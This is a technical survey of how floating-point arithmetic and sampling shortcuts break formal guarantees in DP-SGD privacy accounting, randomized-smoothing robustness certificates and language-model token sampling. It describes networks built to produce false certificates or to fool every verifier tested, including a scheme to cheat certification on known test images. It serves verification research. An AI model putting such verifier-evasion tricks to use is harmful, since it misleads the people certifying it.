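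A record has no effect on batches that don't contain it, so random batches improve privacy. The usual calculation assumes *Poisson sampling*, where each record is included in each batch independently with probability *q*. Many programs instead shuffle the data and split it into equal-sized batches, which is easier to run efficiently, but still report the ε for Poisson sampling.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows how wrong this can be. In one case, the program makes a single pass over the data in 10,000 batches, the noise has a standard deviation of half the gradient limit, and δ is 0.000001. The value of ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling at *q* = 1/10,000, but above 10.99 with shuffling.

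We can check this with a short calculation. Suppose the gradient is a single number between −1 and 1, and an attacker sees the noisy sum for every batch. The attacker wants to know whether a particular record contributes 1 or is a blank that contributes 0.

With Poisson sampling, suppose that all other records contribute 0 and the attacker looks for a sum above 3.25. A batch that contains the record exceeds 3.25 if its noise is above 2.25, or 4.5 standard deviations, which has probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The record joins one batch on average. Any of the 10,000 batches can also exceed 3.25 through noise alone, at 6.5 standard deviations, and these false alarms have a total probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁷.

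With shuffling, suppose that all other records contribute −1 and that each batch has *b* records. Before noise, batches without the special record sum to −*b*. The batch with it sums to −*b* + 2 if the record contributes 1, or −*b* + 1 if it is blank, because the record replaces one that would have contributed −1. The attacker now looks for a sum above −*b* + 4.25. If the record contributes 1, the special batch still exceeds this with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Any of the other 9,999 batches would need noise of 8.5 standard deviations to exceed it, which practically never happens, so almost any false alarm would come from the special batch when the record is blank.

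| Batches | Alarm if the record contributes 1 | Alarm if it is blank | ε must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.94 |
| Shuffled | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.99 |

By the definition of approximate privacy, the last column is log((p₁ − δ)/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the first and second probabilities. If the attacker knew in advance which batch held the record, ε would be about 11.00, so shuffling hides almost nothing in this case.

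The example assumes an attacker who chooses the other records and sees every step, as the definition of privacy allows. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, also from 2024, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues measured leakage by attacking trained models. They found that the privacy of models trained with shuffling had been overstated by up to a factor of four. The gap varied a lot with the settings and what the attacker could see, and some common variations of shuffling leaked even more.

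Practitioners can now avoid reporting the wrong ε. Chua and colleagues built a version of Poisson sampling that works on very large datasets. They also proposed *balls-and-bins* sampling, published in 2025, which puts each record into one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the others. This is nearly as easy to run as shuffling, but a record no longer takes another's place. In practical settings, its ε is similar to or lower than that of Poisson sampling. Someone who has already trained a model with shuffled batches can safely report the ε calculated by assuming the attacker knows the batches.

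Sato's 2026 library contains a machine-checked privacy bound for a form of DP-SGD. The theorem explicitly assumes that each record joins a batch independently, so it does not cover shuffled batches. The bound is also loose. For a small sampling rate *q*, the privacy loss per step shrinks in proportion to *q*, rather than *q*² as in the standard analysis, which makes a thousandfold difference at *q* = 0.001.

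Sato's model also differs from the usual algorithm by adding fresh noise for each record in the batch, not once for the whole batch, so an empty batch gets no noise. Sato reports counterexamples to a well-known lemma behind the standard analysis. In these examples, a dataset has at most one record and an empty batch returns exactly zero. They don't apply to the usual algorithm, which adds noise even when the batch is empty.

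## Robustness certificates from random noise

Random noise can also protect a classifier against tampering. An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a neural network give a different answer. *Randomized smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an input, returns the most common answer and calculates a radius within which no change to the input can alter that answer. As with Laplace noise in differential privacy, the theorem holds for continuous noise, but a floating-point program can violate the guarantee.

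### The smoothing theorem

Take any classifier *f* whose input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The smoothed classifier *g* adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number, and *g*(*x*) is the answer that *f* is most likely to give for the noisy input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if *f* gives this answer with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above 1/2, then *g* gives the same answer for every input at a distance of less than

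*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

from *x*. Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 1 could mean changing one value from black to white, or 100 values by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels each. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

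Suppose an attacker moves the input *x* by a distance *r*. The theorem is proved by finding the worst case among all classifiers that give the original answer with probability *p* at *x*, meaning the one whose probability of giving that answer falls the most. This classifier gives the original answer for the noisy inputs with the lowest ratio of likelihood after the move to likelihood before it. That ratio depends only on a noisy input's position along the direction of the move, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

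Before the move, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(*p*) ahead of the input. Afterwards it is closer by *r*, and the original answer has probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ),

which is above 1/2 as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves the original answer with a probability of at least 61%. Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about *f*, because *f* might be the worst classifier.

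The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues tested images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 49% of them, the classifier was correct and its prediction was certified to a radius of 0.5.

### Counting votes

For a large network, *p* is impossible to calculate exactly, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that answer and calculates a lower bound on *p* that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001. The simplest such bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts

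√(ln(1/α)/(2*n*))

from the vote share, where *n* is the number of copies. For 100,000 copies this is 0.0059. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is standard in practice, gives a tighter bound. Even if all the copies agree, it only proves that *p* is at least α^(1/*n*), or 0.99993, so the radius can never exceed 3.81σ.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* that the certificate describes the ideal classifier *g*, but the running program takes a vote among finitely many noisy copies, so its answer is random. Near the edge of the radius, the true share of noisy copies that keep the original answer may be barely above half, and a finite vote could return a different answer. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when a vote is too close, which limits wrong answers but lets an attacker force abstentions. One remedy is to certify a larger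 share. To guarantee a share of at least 60%, we would subtract σΦ⁻¹(0.6) from the radius, a reduction of 0.13 for σ = 0.5.

### A false certificate for a single number

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give an example in which the input is one number. Let *a* = 210/255, or about 0.82. Their classifier returns 1 if

(*x* − *a*) + *a* = *x*

and 0 otherwise. With real numbers the equation always holds, but floating-point rounding can make it fail.

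They ran the standard procedure at *a* with σ = 0.5, 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. The vote share for 1 was 1.0, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.994. Φ⁻¹ of this bound is 2.52, so the certified radius is 1.26. According to the certificate, the smoothed classifier returns 1 for every brightness from 0 to 1. But at *x* = 0, only 0.82 away, just 46% of the noisy copies passed the test, so the smoothed classifier returns 0. The Clopper–Pearson interval overstates the radius even more, at 1.9.

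Sampling error can't explain this. If the share at *a* were 99.4%, then by the theorem it would still be at least 81% at a distance of 0.82. The observed share there is 46%, with a sampling error of only a fraction of a percentage point.

Decimal arithmetic with two significant digits shows what goes wrong. Let *a* = 0.82. Adding noise of −0.78 gives 0.04 and adding −0.79 gives 0.03, so no noisy copy of 0.82 can equal 0.037. A noisy copy of 0 can, because the noise itself can be 0.037. The classifier tests for this by subtracting 0.82 from its input, adding it back, and checking whether the result equals the input. An input of 0.04 passes, but 0.037 fails because subtracting 0.82 gives −0.783, which rounds to −0.78, and adding 0.82 back gives 0.04.

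Rounding inside *f* does no harm by itself, since the theorem allows any function. The false certificate comes from rounding the sum of *x* and the noise, which gives each input its own set of possible noisy copies. Mironov's attack on Laplace noise exploited the same kind of difference between inputs. The theorem is still true, but it assumes votes under exactly normal noise, and the program counted votes under another distribution.

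### Images with almost no noisy copies in common

When each input is a single number, noisy copies of two nearby inputs still share many values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 brightness values, and the differences accumulate across them. With σ = 1, Voráček and Hein found, for each brightness value of at least 5/255, another value at most 2/255 away. The probability that a noisy copy of the first value could also have come from the second was less than 0.99.

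If at least half of an image's values are this bright, one can choose a second image that could have produced a given noisy copy of the first with probability at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. Even among 100,000 noisy copies of the first image, the chance that the second could have produced any of them is at most about 2%. The votes at the first image therefore provide almost no information about the second. With ideal noise, the two images' distributions of noisy copies would overlap heavily. The images are at most 0.43 apart, so the total variation distance between those distributions would be at most 0.17.

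Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that recognizes noisy copies of one chosen image. It applies the earlier test to each of the 3,072 values and returns 1 only if all pass. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 3.81 around the image, the most that 100,000 samples allow. They then raised 512 randomly chosen values by 1/255 in each CIFAR-10 test image, which moved the image a distance of less than 0.09. At most 20% of the noisy copies of a changed image passed the test for the original.

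A larger version stores 1,000 test images. The ten CIFAR-10 classes form two groups of five, and the classifier has to name the group. If a noisy input passes the test for a stored image, the classifier returns that image's group. Otherwise, it only checks whether the first brightness value is above 127/255. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 3 around all 1,000 images, and all the answers are correct. Yet every one of these images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. To construct it, an attacker lowers all the values except the first by 1/255, so that noisy copies fail the test, and moves the first value by 240/255 to change the answer. (This can push values outside the legal range of brightness, but the certificate covers such inputs too.)

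This classifier is useless for new images, but it could be used to cheat on certification. Voráček and Hein describe a company that uses it for known test images and an ordinary network for everything else, so an agency that certified the product on those test images would see excellent results. Voráček and Hein compare this to the car makers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests. Standard linear layers and ReLU units are enough to build the stored-image part, so an inspector might not notice anything unusual about the architecture.

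### Drawing the rounded noise directly

One simpler repair would be to treat the rounding error as a tiny attack and prove that it never changes the network's answer. This requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change. For the networks in use, multiplying the limits for each layer gives a bound of 10³⁰ or more, which is far too large to help.

Another idea is to round every noisy value to a coarse grid before classifying it. With rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ and a grid spacing of 10⁻², an error has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of changing the rounded value. Voráček and Hein estimate that about 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images would be unaffected, but only 86% of noisy ImageNet images, which have 150,528 values each. The method also still uses the library's normal sampler, whose errors are unknown.

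Their own repair keeps the coarse grid and replaces the sampler. It applies to images whose brightness values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and has five steps:

1. Put a rounding step in front of the network. It rounds each noisy value to the nearest whole number and cuts off extreme values. The theorem holds for any classifier, including this combination, so the formula for the radius stays the same.
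2. Work out the distribution of a rounded value. Apart from the cut-off ends, brightness *x* becomes *t* with a probability equal to the area under the normal curve between *t* − 1/2 and *t* + 1/2. Because *x* is a whole number, its table is the table for 0 shifted by *x*, so one table is enough.
3. Calculate the cumulative probabilities in this table with high-precision arithmetic, as multiples of 2⁻⁶⁴.
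4. For each brightness value, flip a fair coin 64 times, read the flips as a whole number and look up the corresponding noise in the table.
5. If the number falls exactly on a boundary between two entries, count the whole noisy copy as a vote against the answer.

The 64 flips determine a uniform real number to within 2⁻⁶⁴. The table has about 4,000 boundaries, so the flips fail to determine the entry with probability at most 2⁻⁵². Over 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the probability that this happens even once is less than four in a million. If it does happen, the last step keeps the certificate valid.

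The program never adds floating-point noise to an image, and its only assumption about randomness is a fair coin. Attacks on the pseudorandom generator that replaces the coin are a separate problem. The program uses a finite table, but the proof can use continuous noise because the rounding counts as part of the classifier. This discretization therefore adds no error to the radius formula.

Replacing the noise in the theorem itself works less well. Haowen Lin and colleagues did this in a 2021 method for integer-only networks, calculating the radius from a discrete version of Φ⁻¹. According to Voráček and Hein, this method can certify only whole-number radii when σ is one grid step, even though changing two values by one step each gives a distance of √2. They also found an error in the proof, which requires different probabilities to give different values of the discrete Φ⁻¹, although that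 function is constant over ranges of probabilities.

The repair adds little time if the program reuses the same noise for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and certifying an ImageNet image, using 10,000 copies, took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65. Drawing fresh noise for each image raised the times to 31.7 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 129 seconds for ImageNet. With reused noise, each certificate still fails with probability at most α, but several may fail together.

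For inputs that are not whole numbers, one can first round the input to a grid, then reduce the radius by the distance the input moved. For an input with 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 1/1000, the reduction is at most 0.028.

### Ordinary networks

On the one-number example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which correctly excludes the point at 0.82. The repair made almost no difference on ordinary networks. The table shows the share of 500 CIFAR-10 test images that a network classified correctly and the program certified at the given radius.

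| σ | Radius | Standard procedure | Repaired procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 11.0% | 11.2% |

In all of Voráček and Hein's CIFAR-10 experiments, the two procedures' results differed by at most one percentage point, in either direction, so a researcher who trained such a network honestly has little reason to withdraw results obtained with the standard procedure. But these comparisons cannot rule out individual false certificates or protect against a supplier who designs a network to produce them. Since the repair has so little downside for images, anyone who wants a guarantee should use it.

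### The disputed earlier attack

Before this counterexample, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, reported an attack on smoothed classifiers. Because rounding can make a calculated radius slightly larger than the true one, they find a point at the edge of the calculated radius, in the direction most likely to change the answer, and try many neighbouring floating-point inputs.

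The attack works on linear classifiers, whose exact radius has a simple formula. On random linear classifiers, it succeeded about half the time when the size of the change was also computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and about 5% of the time when a rigorous upper bound on that size was used instead. Interval arithmetic, which calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits for every result, reduced both rates to zero.

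The attack on smoothing targeted a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It used 1,000 changed versions of each image and succeeded if the vote went against the original answer for any of them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on certified images, by the number of noisy copies that voted.

| σ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
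| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suspect that chance explains it. A certificate is false only if the ideal smoothed classifier changes its answer, and a narrow majority in one vote doesn't establish that. If 60% of all possible noisy copies of a changed image get the original answer, the certificate holds for that image, but a vote among 100 copies will still go the wrong way about 2% of the time. Across 1,000 such images, each with fresh noise, at least one certificate will almost certainly appear false. With 10,000 copies per vote, a wrong majority would practically never occur.

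The success rates fall sharply with more copies, as this explanation predicts, whereas more copies would not reduce the rounding errors. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the failure probability of smoothing. Some of their attacks may have been real, but the experiment can't distinguish them from unlucky votes. Voráček and Hein's one-number example doesn't have this weakness, because 46% of 100,000 votes is far below half.

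### What a proof assistant should check

A formal proof of the smoothing theorem would not have prevented any of these false certificates. A more useful statement describes the program:

*For every classifier on whole-number images and every image x, if the coin flips are fair and independent, then with probability at least 1 − α the program either abstains or returns an answer and a radius such that the smoothed classifier gives that answer for every whole-number image within the radius of x.*

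The definition of the smoothed classifier should use the finite table of rounded noise. The proof then needs the smoothing theorem and the fact that the table describes rounded normal noise, both of which involve continuous distributions. The remaining steps are the table lookup, the bound on the vote share and the radius calculation, which has to round down. The lookup and the vote involve only finitely many coin flips, so a discrete program logic such as Eris could handle them, with α as the error credit.

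No one appears to have checked this statement. The closest work on smoothing is *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), who report that they formalized all their theoretical results in Lean. They use a second smoothed model to choose the noise level σ for each input, because small σ works better for small radii and large σ for large ones. If the choice of σ can't change within one radius and the answer at that σ can't change within another, the final answer can't change within the smaller of the two. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 20% more images at radius 0.75 than earlier methods with input-dependent noise.

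Their written proof relies on an earlier lemma that σΦ⁻¹(*p*) changes by no more than the distance the input moves. It is worth checking whether the Lean version proves this lemma or assumes it. Either way, the theorem is about ideal normal noise, so Voráček and Hein's counterexample does not contradict it. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also improves the ideal guarantee, with a new formula for the radius and tighter confidence intervals for the vote shares.

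Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations, behave differently in different environments, and misled every verifier tested. Smoothing tolerates any rounding inside the network, but only if the same function runs during certification and in use. A certificate calculated on one kind of processor may not apply if the network behaves differently on another.

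*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a machine-checked treatment of floating-point networks for a method that doesn't use noise. The method certifies an input if the winning class leads every other class by more than a Lipschitz constant times the radius. Tobler and colleagues had already built a formally verified certifier of this kind, which calculates with exact fractions but assumes that the network does too. Murray searched for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers at the usual radii and found none.

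Murray then added a huge constant to the last hidden layer of each network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in floating point. The changed network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of the approved images. For the CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

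Murray's repair increases the required lead by a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius. Rocq has checked the theory, taking some standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. The certifier Murray ran in the experiments is a separate Python program without a formal proof.

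## Sampling tokens from a language model

Language models write text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens for GPT-2). Each step has finitely many outcomes, and so does a whole text if its length has a limit. A `PMF` therefore describes the ideal model exactly, without the discretization needed for the continuous noise in differential privacy and randomized smoothing. The arithmetic that turns the probabilities into a choice can still go wrong, and so can the software around it.

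### From scores to tokens

At each step, the network calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_V into probabilities:

π_i = e^(ℓ_i/*T*) / Σ e^(ℓ_j/*T*), with the sum over all tokens *j*.

Lowering the *temperature* *T* shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest logits. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature 1, and 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at temperature 0.5. Many samplers also truncate the distribution. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches *p*. At temperature 1 in the example, *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.9 each remove the third token, and the other two then have probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269.

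Users mostly want to prove one of these claims:

- A forbidden token never appears. To arrange this, the program sets the token's logit to −∞, which is called *masking*, and softmax then gives it probability 0.
- A rare bad output has at most some small probability.
- A faster way of generating text leaves the distribution of the output unchanged.

### The Gumbel-max trick

The obvious way to draw a token is to add up the probabilities one by one until the total passes a uniform random number. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that most modern inference engines, including the widely used vLLM, instead use the *Gumbel-max trick*, which is more efficient on graphics processors. The program draws an independent uniform number *u_i* between 0 and 1 for every token and picks the token with the highest value of

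ln π_i + *g_i*, where *g_i* = −ln(−ln *u_i*).

The random number *g_i* follows what is called the Gumbel distribution. To see why the trick works, write *E_i* for −ln *u_i*. The score is then ln(π_i/*E_i*), so the winner is the token with the smallest *E_i*/π_i. Since *E_i* exceeds *t* with probability e^(−*t*), we can think of *E_i*/π_i as the time at which an alarm clock for token *i* rings, where likelier tokens have faster clocks. The clock for token *i* is still silent at time *t* with probability e^(−π_i *t*). The probability that it rings first is

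∫ π_i e^(−π_i *t*) · Π e^(−π_j *t*) d*t* = ∫ π_i e^(−*t*) d*t* = π_i,

where the product is over all other tokens and the integral runs from 0 to infinity. The exponents combine because the probabilities add up to 1.

### A ceiling on the noise

The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴. If *u_i* can't be any closer to 1 than that, *g_i* can't exceed

−ln(−ln(1 − 2⁻²⁴)) ≈ 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.64.

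An unlikely token needs a large *g_i* to be selected, so this ceiling makes unlikely tokens rarer than they should be. Zheng, Chen and colleagues discovered this effect in *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024). They derived the exact distribution that results when *g_i* is treated as an ideal Gumbel number conditioned on staying below the ceiling.

With two tokens, the derivation is short. Let the rarer one have probability *p*, and write ε for 2⁻²⁴. The ceiling means that neither *E* can be smaller than ε (up to a negligible error). An exponential waiting time has no memory, so given that it exceeds ε, the excess is again exponential. We can therefore write the two numbers as ε + *A* for the rare token and ε + *B* for the common one, where *A* and *B* are ordinary exponential draws. The rare token wins if (ε + *A*)/*p* is less than (ε + *B*)/(1 − *p*),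 which rearranges to

*B* > *A*(1 − *p*)/*p* + ε(1/*p* − 2).

Without the last term, this would happen with probability *p*. The last term multiplies the probability by e^(−ε(1/*p* − 2)), so the rare token wins with probability

*p* · exp((2 − 1/*p*) · 2⁻²⁴).

This model leaves out the spacing between the values that real programs can produce. If *u* comes from an evenly spaced grid of 2²⁴ points, the smallest possible values of *E* are close to ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, each with probability ε. For a very small *p*, adding up the rare token's chances of winning with each value gives about ε/(e^(ε/*p*) − 1). The table shows how much of its intended probability the rare token keeps under each assumption.

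| Intended probability | Truncated noise | Grid of 2²⁴ points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 55.1% | 73.1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.26% | 1.5% |

The two-token error, measured by total variation distance, is always below 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006), so most claims about a single draw still hold, but claims about the ratio of two probabilities do not. The total error can be larger when there are many unlikely tokens. For example, if 100,000 tokens have probability 10⁻⁷ each, together they should appear 1% of the time, but by Zheng and colleagues' general formula they appear only 0.55% of the time.

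Truncation always lowers the probability of the least likely token and never lowers that of the most likely one. If the least likely token is harmful, an upper bound on its probability therefore still holds. But a test with the truncated sampler could underestimate how often that token appears in use if the model runs with a different sampler. With 64-bit numbers, the ceiling rises to 36.74 and the distortion affects only probabilities around 10⁻¹⁶.

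### When the ceiling changed the results

Zheng and colleagues noticed the problem in *masked diffusion models*, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, whereas most language models write from left to right. Earlier papers had reported that, with enough steps, masked diffusion models wrote better text than left-to-right ones. They measured this by *generative perplexity*, which is low when another language model assigns the text high probability. But the text had little variety, and at 50,000 steps one sample consisted largely of the word "lane".

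To find the cause, they generated eight texts in 2,048 steps with each of three versions of the sampler. The third used 64-bit numbers but capped them at the 32-bit ceiling. Entropy measures the variety of tokens in a text.

| Numbers used by the sampler | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit ceiling | 5.12 | 28.64 |

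Masked diffusion models appeared to outperform left-to-right models because a rounding problem in the sampler made their text more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. The ceiling that rounding puts on the sampler's random numbers is enough to reproduce this effect. After correcting the sampler, Zheng and colleagues found a perplexity of around 100 for masked diffusion models, compared with less than 40 for a left-to-right model of the same design.

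The number of steps matters because the sampler draws an outcome for every blank at every step, and "stay blank" is almost always the most likely outcome. In the first of 2,048 steps, a blank fills in with probability 1/2,048, so a word that the network gives probability 0.001 has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. By the two-outcome formula, the word keeps 89% of that probability. With 50,000 steps, its first-step probability is 2 × 10⁻⁸, and it keeps only 5%. The ceiling also changes which blanks the program fills first, because a blank with one likely word loses less probability than a blank with many unlikely ones. Zheng and colleagues consider this the main reason for the loss of variety.

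They found no notable problem in models that choose one token at a time, even with 32-bit numbers. This fits the calculation, since a word with probability 0.001 keeps almost all of that probability when tokens are chosen singly. Left-to-right models such as Llama often sample with PyTorch's `torch.multinomial`, which uses an equivalent of the Gumbel-max trick. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, tested this function on an artificial distribution with a long tail of rare outcomes. Over 400,000 draws, the tail appeared 0.993 ± 0.011 times as often as it should, so they saw no sign of truncation. The test covers the tail as a whole and can't rule out a distortion near 10⁻⁷, because an outcome that rare would appear only 0.04 times on average in that many draws.

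### Drafting with a smaller model

A left-to-right model runs once for every token and spends most of each run reading its weights from memory. *Speculative decoding* saves time by having a smaller, faster model draft several tokens. The large model, called the target, then checks them all in one run. The rule for accepting drafts, known as *speculative sampling*, is designed to preserve the target's output distribution exactly.

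Let *p* be the target's distribution for the next token and *q* the draft model's. The program draws a token *x* from *q* and accepts it with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). If it rejects *x*, it draws a replacement from the *residual distribution*, which gives each token *y* a probability proportional to max(0, *p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)).

Suppose that there are two tokens, A and B, with target probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and draft probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

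| Drafted token | Probability | Accepted with probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 0.6 to A |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 to B |
| A, then rejected | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | | 0.2 to B |

The residual is zero for A and positive for B, so every rejection produces B. The total probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, matching the target.

The general proof follows the same steps. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, gives a short version. The program drafts and accepts *y* with probability

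*q*(*y*) · min(1, *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) = min(*p*(*y*), *q*(*y*)).

The program therefore rejects with total probability 1 − Σ min(*p*, *q*), which equals Σ max(0, *p* − *q*) because *p* adds up to 1. We divide by the same number to make the residual probabilities add up to 1, so the two cancel, and the program returns *y* as a replacement with probability max(0, *p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)). Adding the probability that it proposes and accepts *y*, which is min(*p*(*y*), *q*(*y*)), gives *p*(*y*).

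The rejection probability is the total variation distance between *p* and *q*, which is 0.2 here. Speculative sampling is a practical use of the coupling mentioned earlier, in which two draws from different distributions differ as rarely as possible. A bad draft model makes sampling slower but no less accurate.

For longer texts, the argument applies to each position, given the tokens before it. After the first rejection, the program discards the remaining drafts, because they were generated to follow the rejected token. If it accepts every draft, it draws one more token from the target, whose distribution it has already calculated.

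The proof requires *q* to be the distribution the draft was sampled from. If the program records a probability of 0.8 for A but drafts it with probability 0.9 because of a different temperature setting, it returns A with probability 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 instead of 0.6.

Chordiya checked an implementation of speculative decoding by generating about 9,200 tokens with it and about as many without it. A statistical test found no difference in how often each token appeared (*p*-value 0.976). This test can still miss changes in token order or text length.

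### When the rules read the wrong text

Inference engines usually adjust the logits before applying softmax, using code called *processors* that can, for example, mask forbidden tokens, enforce a minimum length or add a watermark. The theorem then applies to the adjusted distribution, and each processor must receive the same text as it would without drafting.

In *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether real engines meet this condition. They looked mainly at *prompt lookup*, where the engine has no draft model and copies drafts from earlier text that matches the last few tokens. They used tiny random networks with vocabularies of 7 to 10 tokens and outputs of at most 3 or 4 tokens, so they could calculate the probability of every possible output. For each of 26 configurations of two libraries, Transformers and llama-cpp-python,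 they generated 200,000 outputs with drafting and 200,000 without. They fixed the events to compare and the decision rules before the main experiment, and calculated confidence bounds that hold for all the comparisons at once.

The experiments confirmed two causes of error. One is that processors in llama-cpp-python read a buffer that includes draft tokens the target model has not yet checked. If the minimum length is three tokens and the engine has produced two, the processor should prevent the text from ending, but it counts the unchecked drafts toward the minimum and allows the text to end.

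The fault in the Transformers library comes from processors that store state between calls. Two examples are the SynthID watermark, which stores recent tokens, and *classifier-free guidance*, which compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and keeps its own copy of the text. During prompt lookup, the library runs these processors on draft tokens, but it does not undo the changes to their state if it later rejects the drafts.

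Each number in the table is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the output distributions with and without drafting.

| Library | Processor | Distance at least |
|---|---|---|
| llama-cpp-python | Minimum length of 3 | 0.15 |
| llama-cpp-python | Different permitted tokens at even and odd positions | 0.11 |
| Transformers | SynthID watermark | 0.64 |
| Transformers | Classifier-free guidance | 0.014 |

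To confirm the causes, Ding and colleagues wrote a small repair for each and drew fresh samples. On the events they had chosen in advance, the repaired engines differed from ordinary decoding by at most 0.0032, while the unrepaired ones failed again. They repaired guidance but did not separately repair the watermark, whose failure has the same cause. Plain sampling passed in both libraries, as did several processors, including llama-cpp-python's repetition penalties and its own grammar rules. Ding and colleagues call these results "not rejected" rather than correct because the tests might have missed a small difference.

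They also tested guidance on SmolLM2, a small real model with 135 million parameters. They chose one prompt about Paris from a pilot study and a set of 1,021 possible first tokens, then sent 1,024 requests with each method. The first token was in the set 80.4% of the time with ordinary decoding but only 14.2% with prompt lookup. Allowing for sampling error, the difference is at least 60.26 percentage points. The share was 81.4% with a version of guidance that rebuilds its notes from the correct text.

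This result shows that the defect can have a very large effect on a trained model. Ding and colleagues selected a prompt from a pilot, so the result doesn't show how often that happens, as they acknowledge. They also say that ordinary workloads, long texts and production-scale models remain untested.

### Tokens with probability zero

In the test with even and odd positions, llama-cpp-python produced a masked token in 23,335 of the 200,000 outputs with drafting, and in none without it. The masked token had probability zero in the intended distribution, so a theorem that it never appears would have been true of the formal model, but the program violated it in about 12% of the outputs with drafting.

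Ding and colleagues found the same kind of failure in vLLM 0.8.5, an older release. When it checked drafts, it ignored several of the user's settings, including lists of permitted tokens and of banned words. These defects were already public. Ding and colleagues conclude from the source code that a later release either fixes them or doesn't allow those settings to be used with drafts. An older part of version 0.8.5 also returned tokens outside the top-*k* and top-*p* limits when requests had fixed random seeds. They suspect the seeded sampling code but did not confirm the cause, and vLLM has since removed the older part.

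Finite-precision arithmetic can also let a forbidden token through. *CertMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking, gives a proof of the Gumbel-max trick that covers masked tokens. A masked token scores −∞ and every permitted token has a finite score, so a masked token is never chosen. The proof assumes every *u* lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a grammar rule permits only one token, such as a closing bracket, and the program draws *u* = 0 for it. Then −ln *u* is infinite and *g* is −∞, so the closing bracket also scores −∞ and ties with all the masked tokens. A routine that returns the first of several equal maxima would pick whatever token comes first in the vocabulary. On a grid of 2²⁴ points that includes 0, this happens about once in 17 million such draws.

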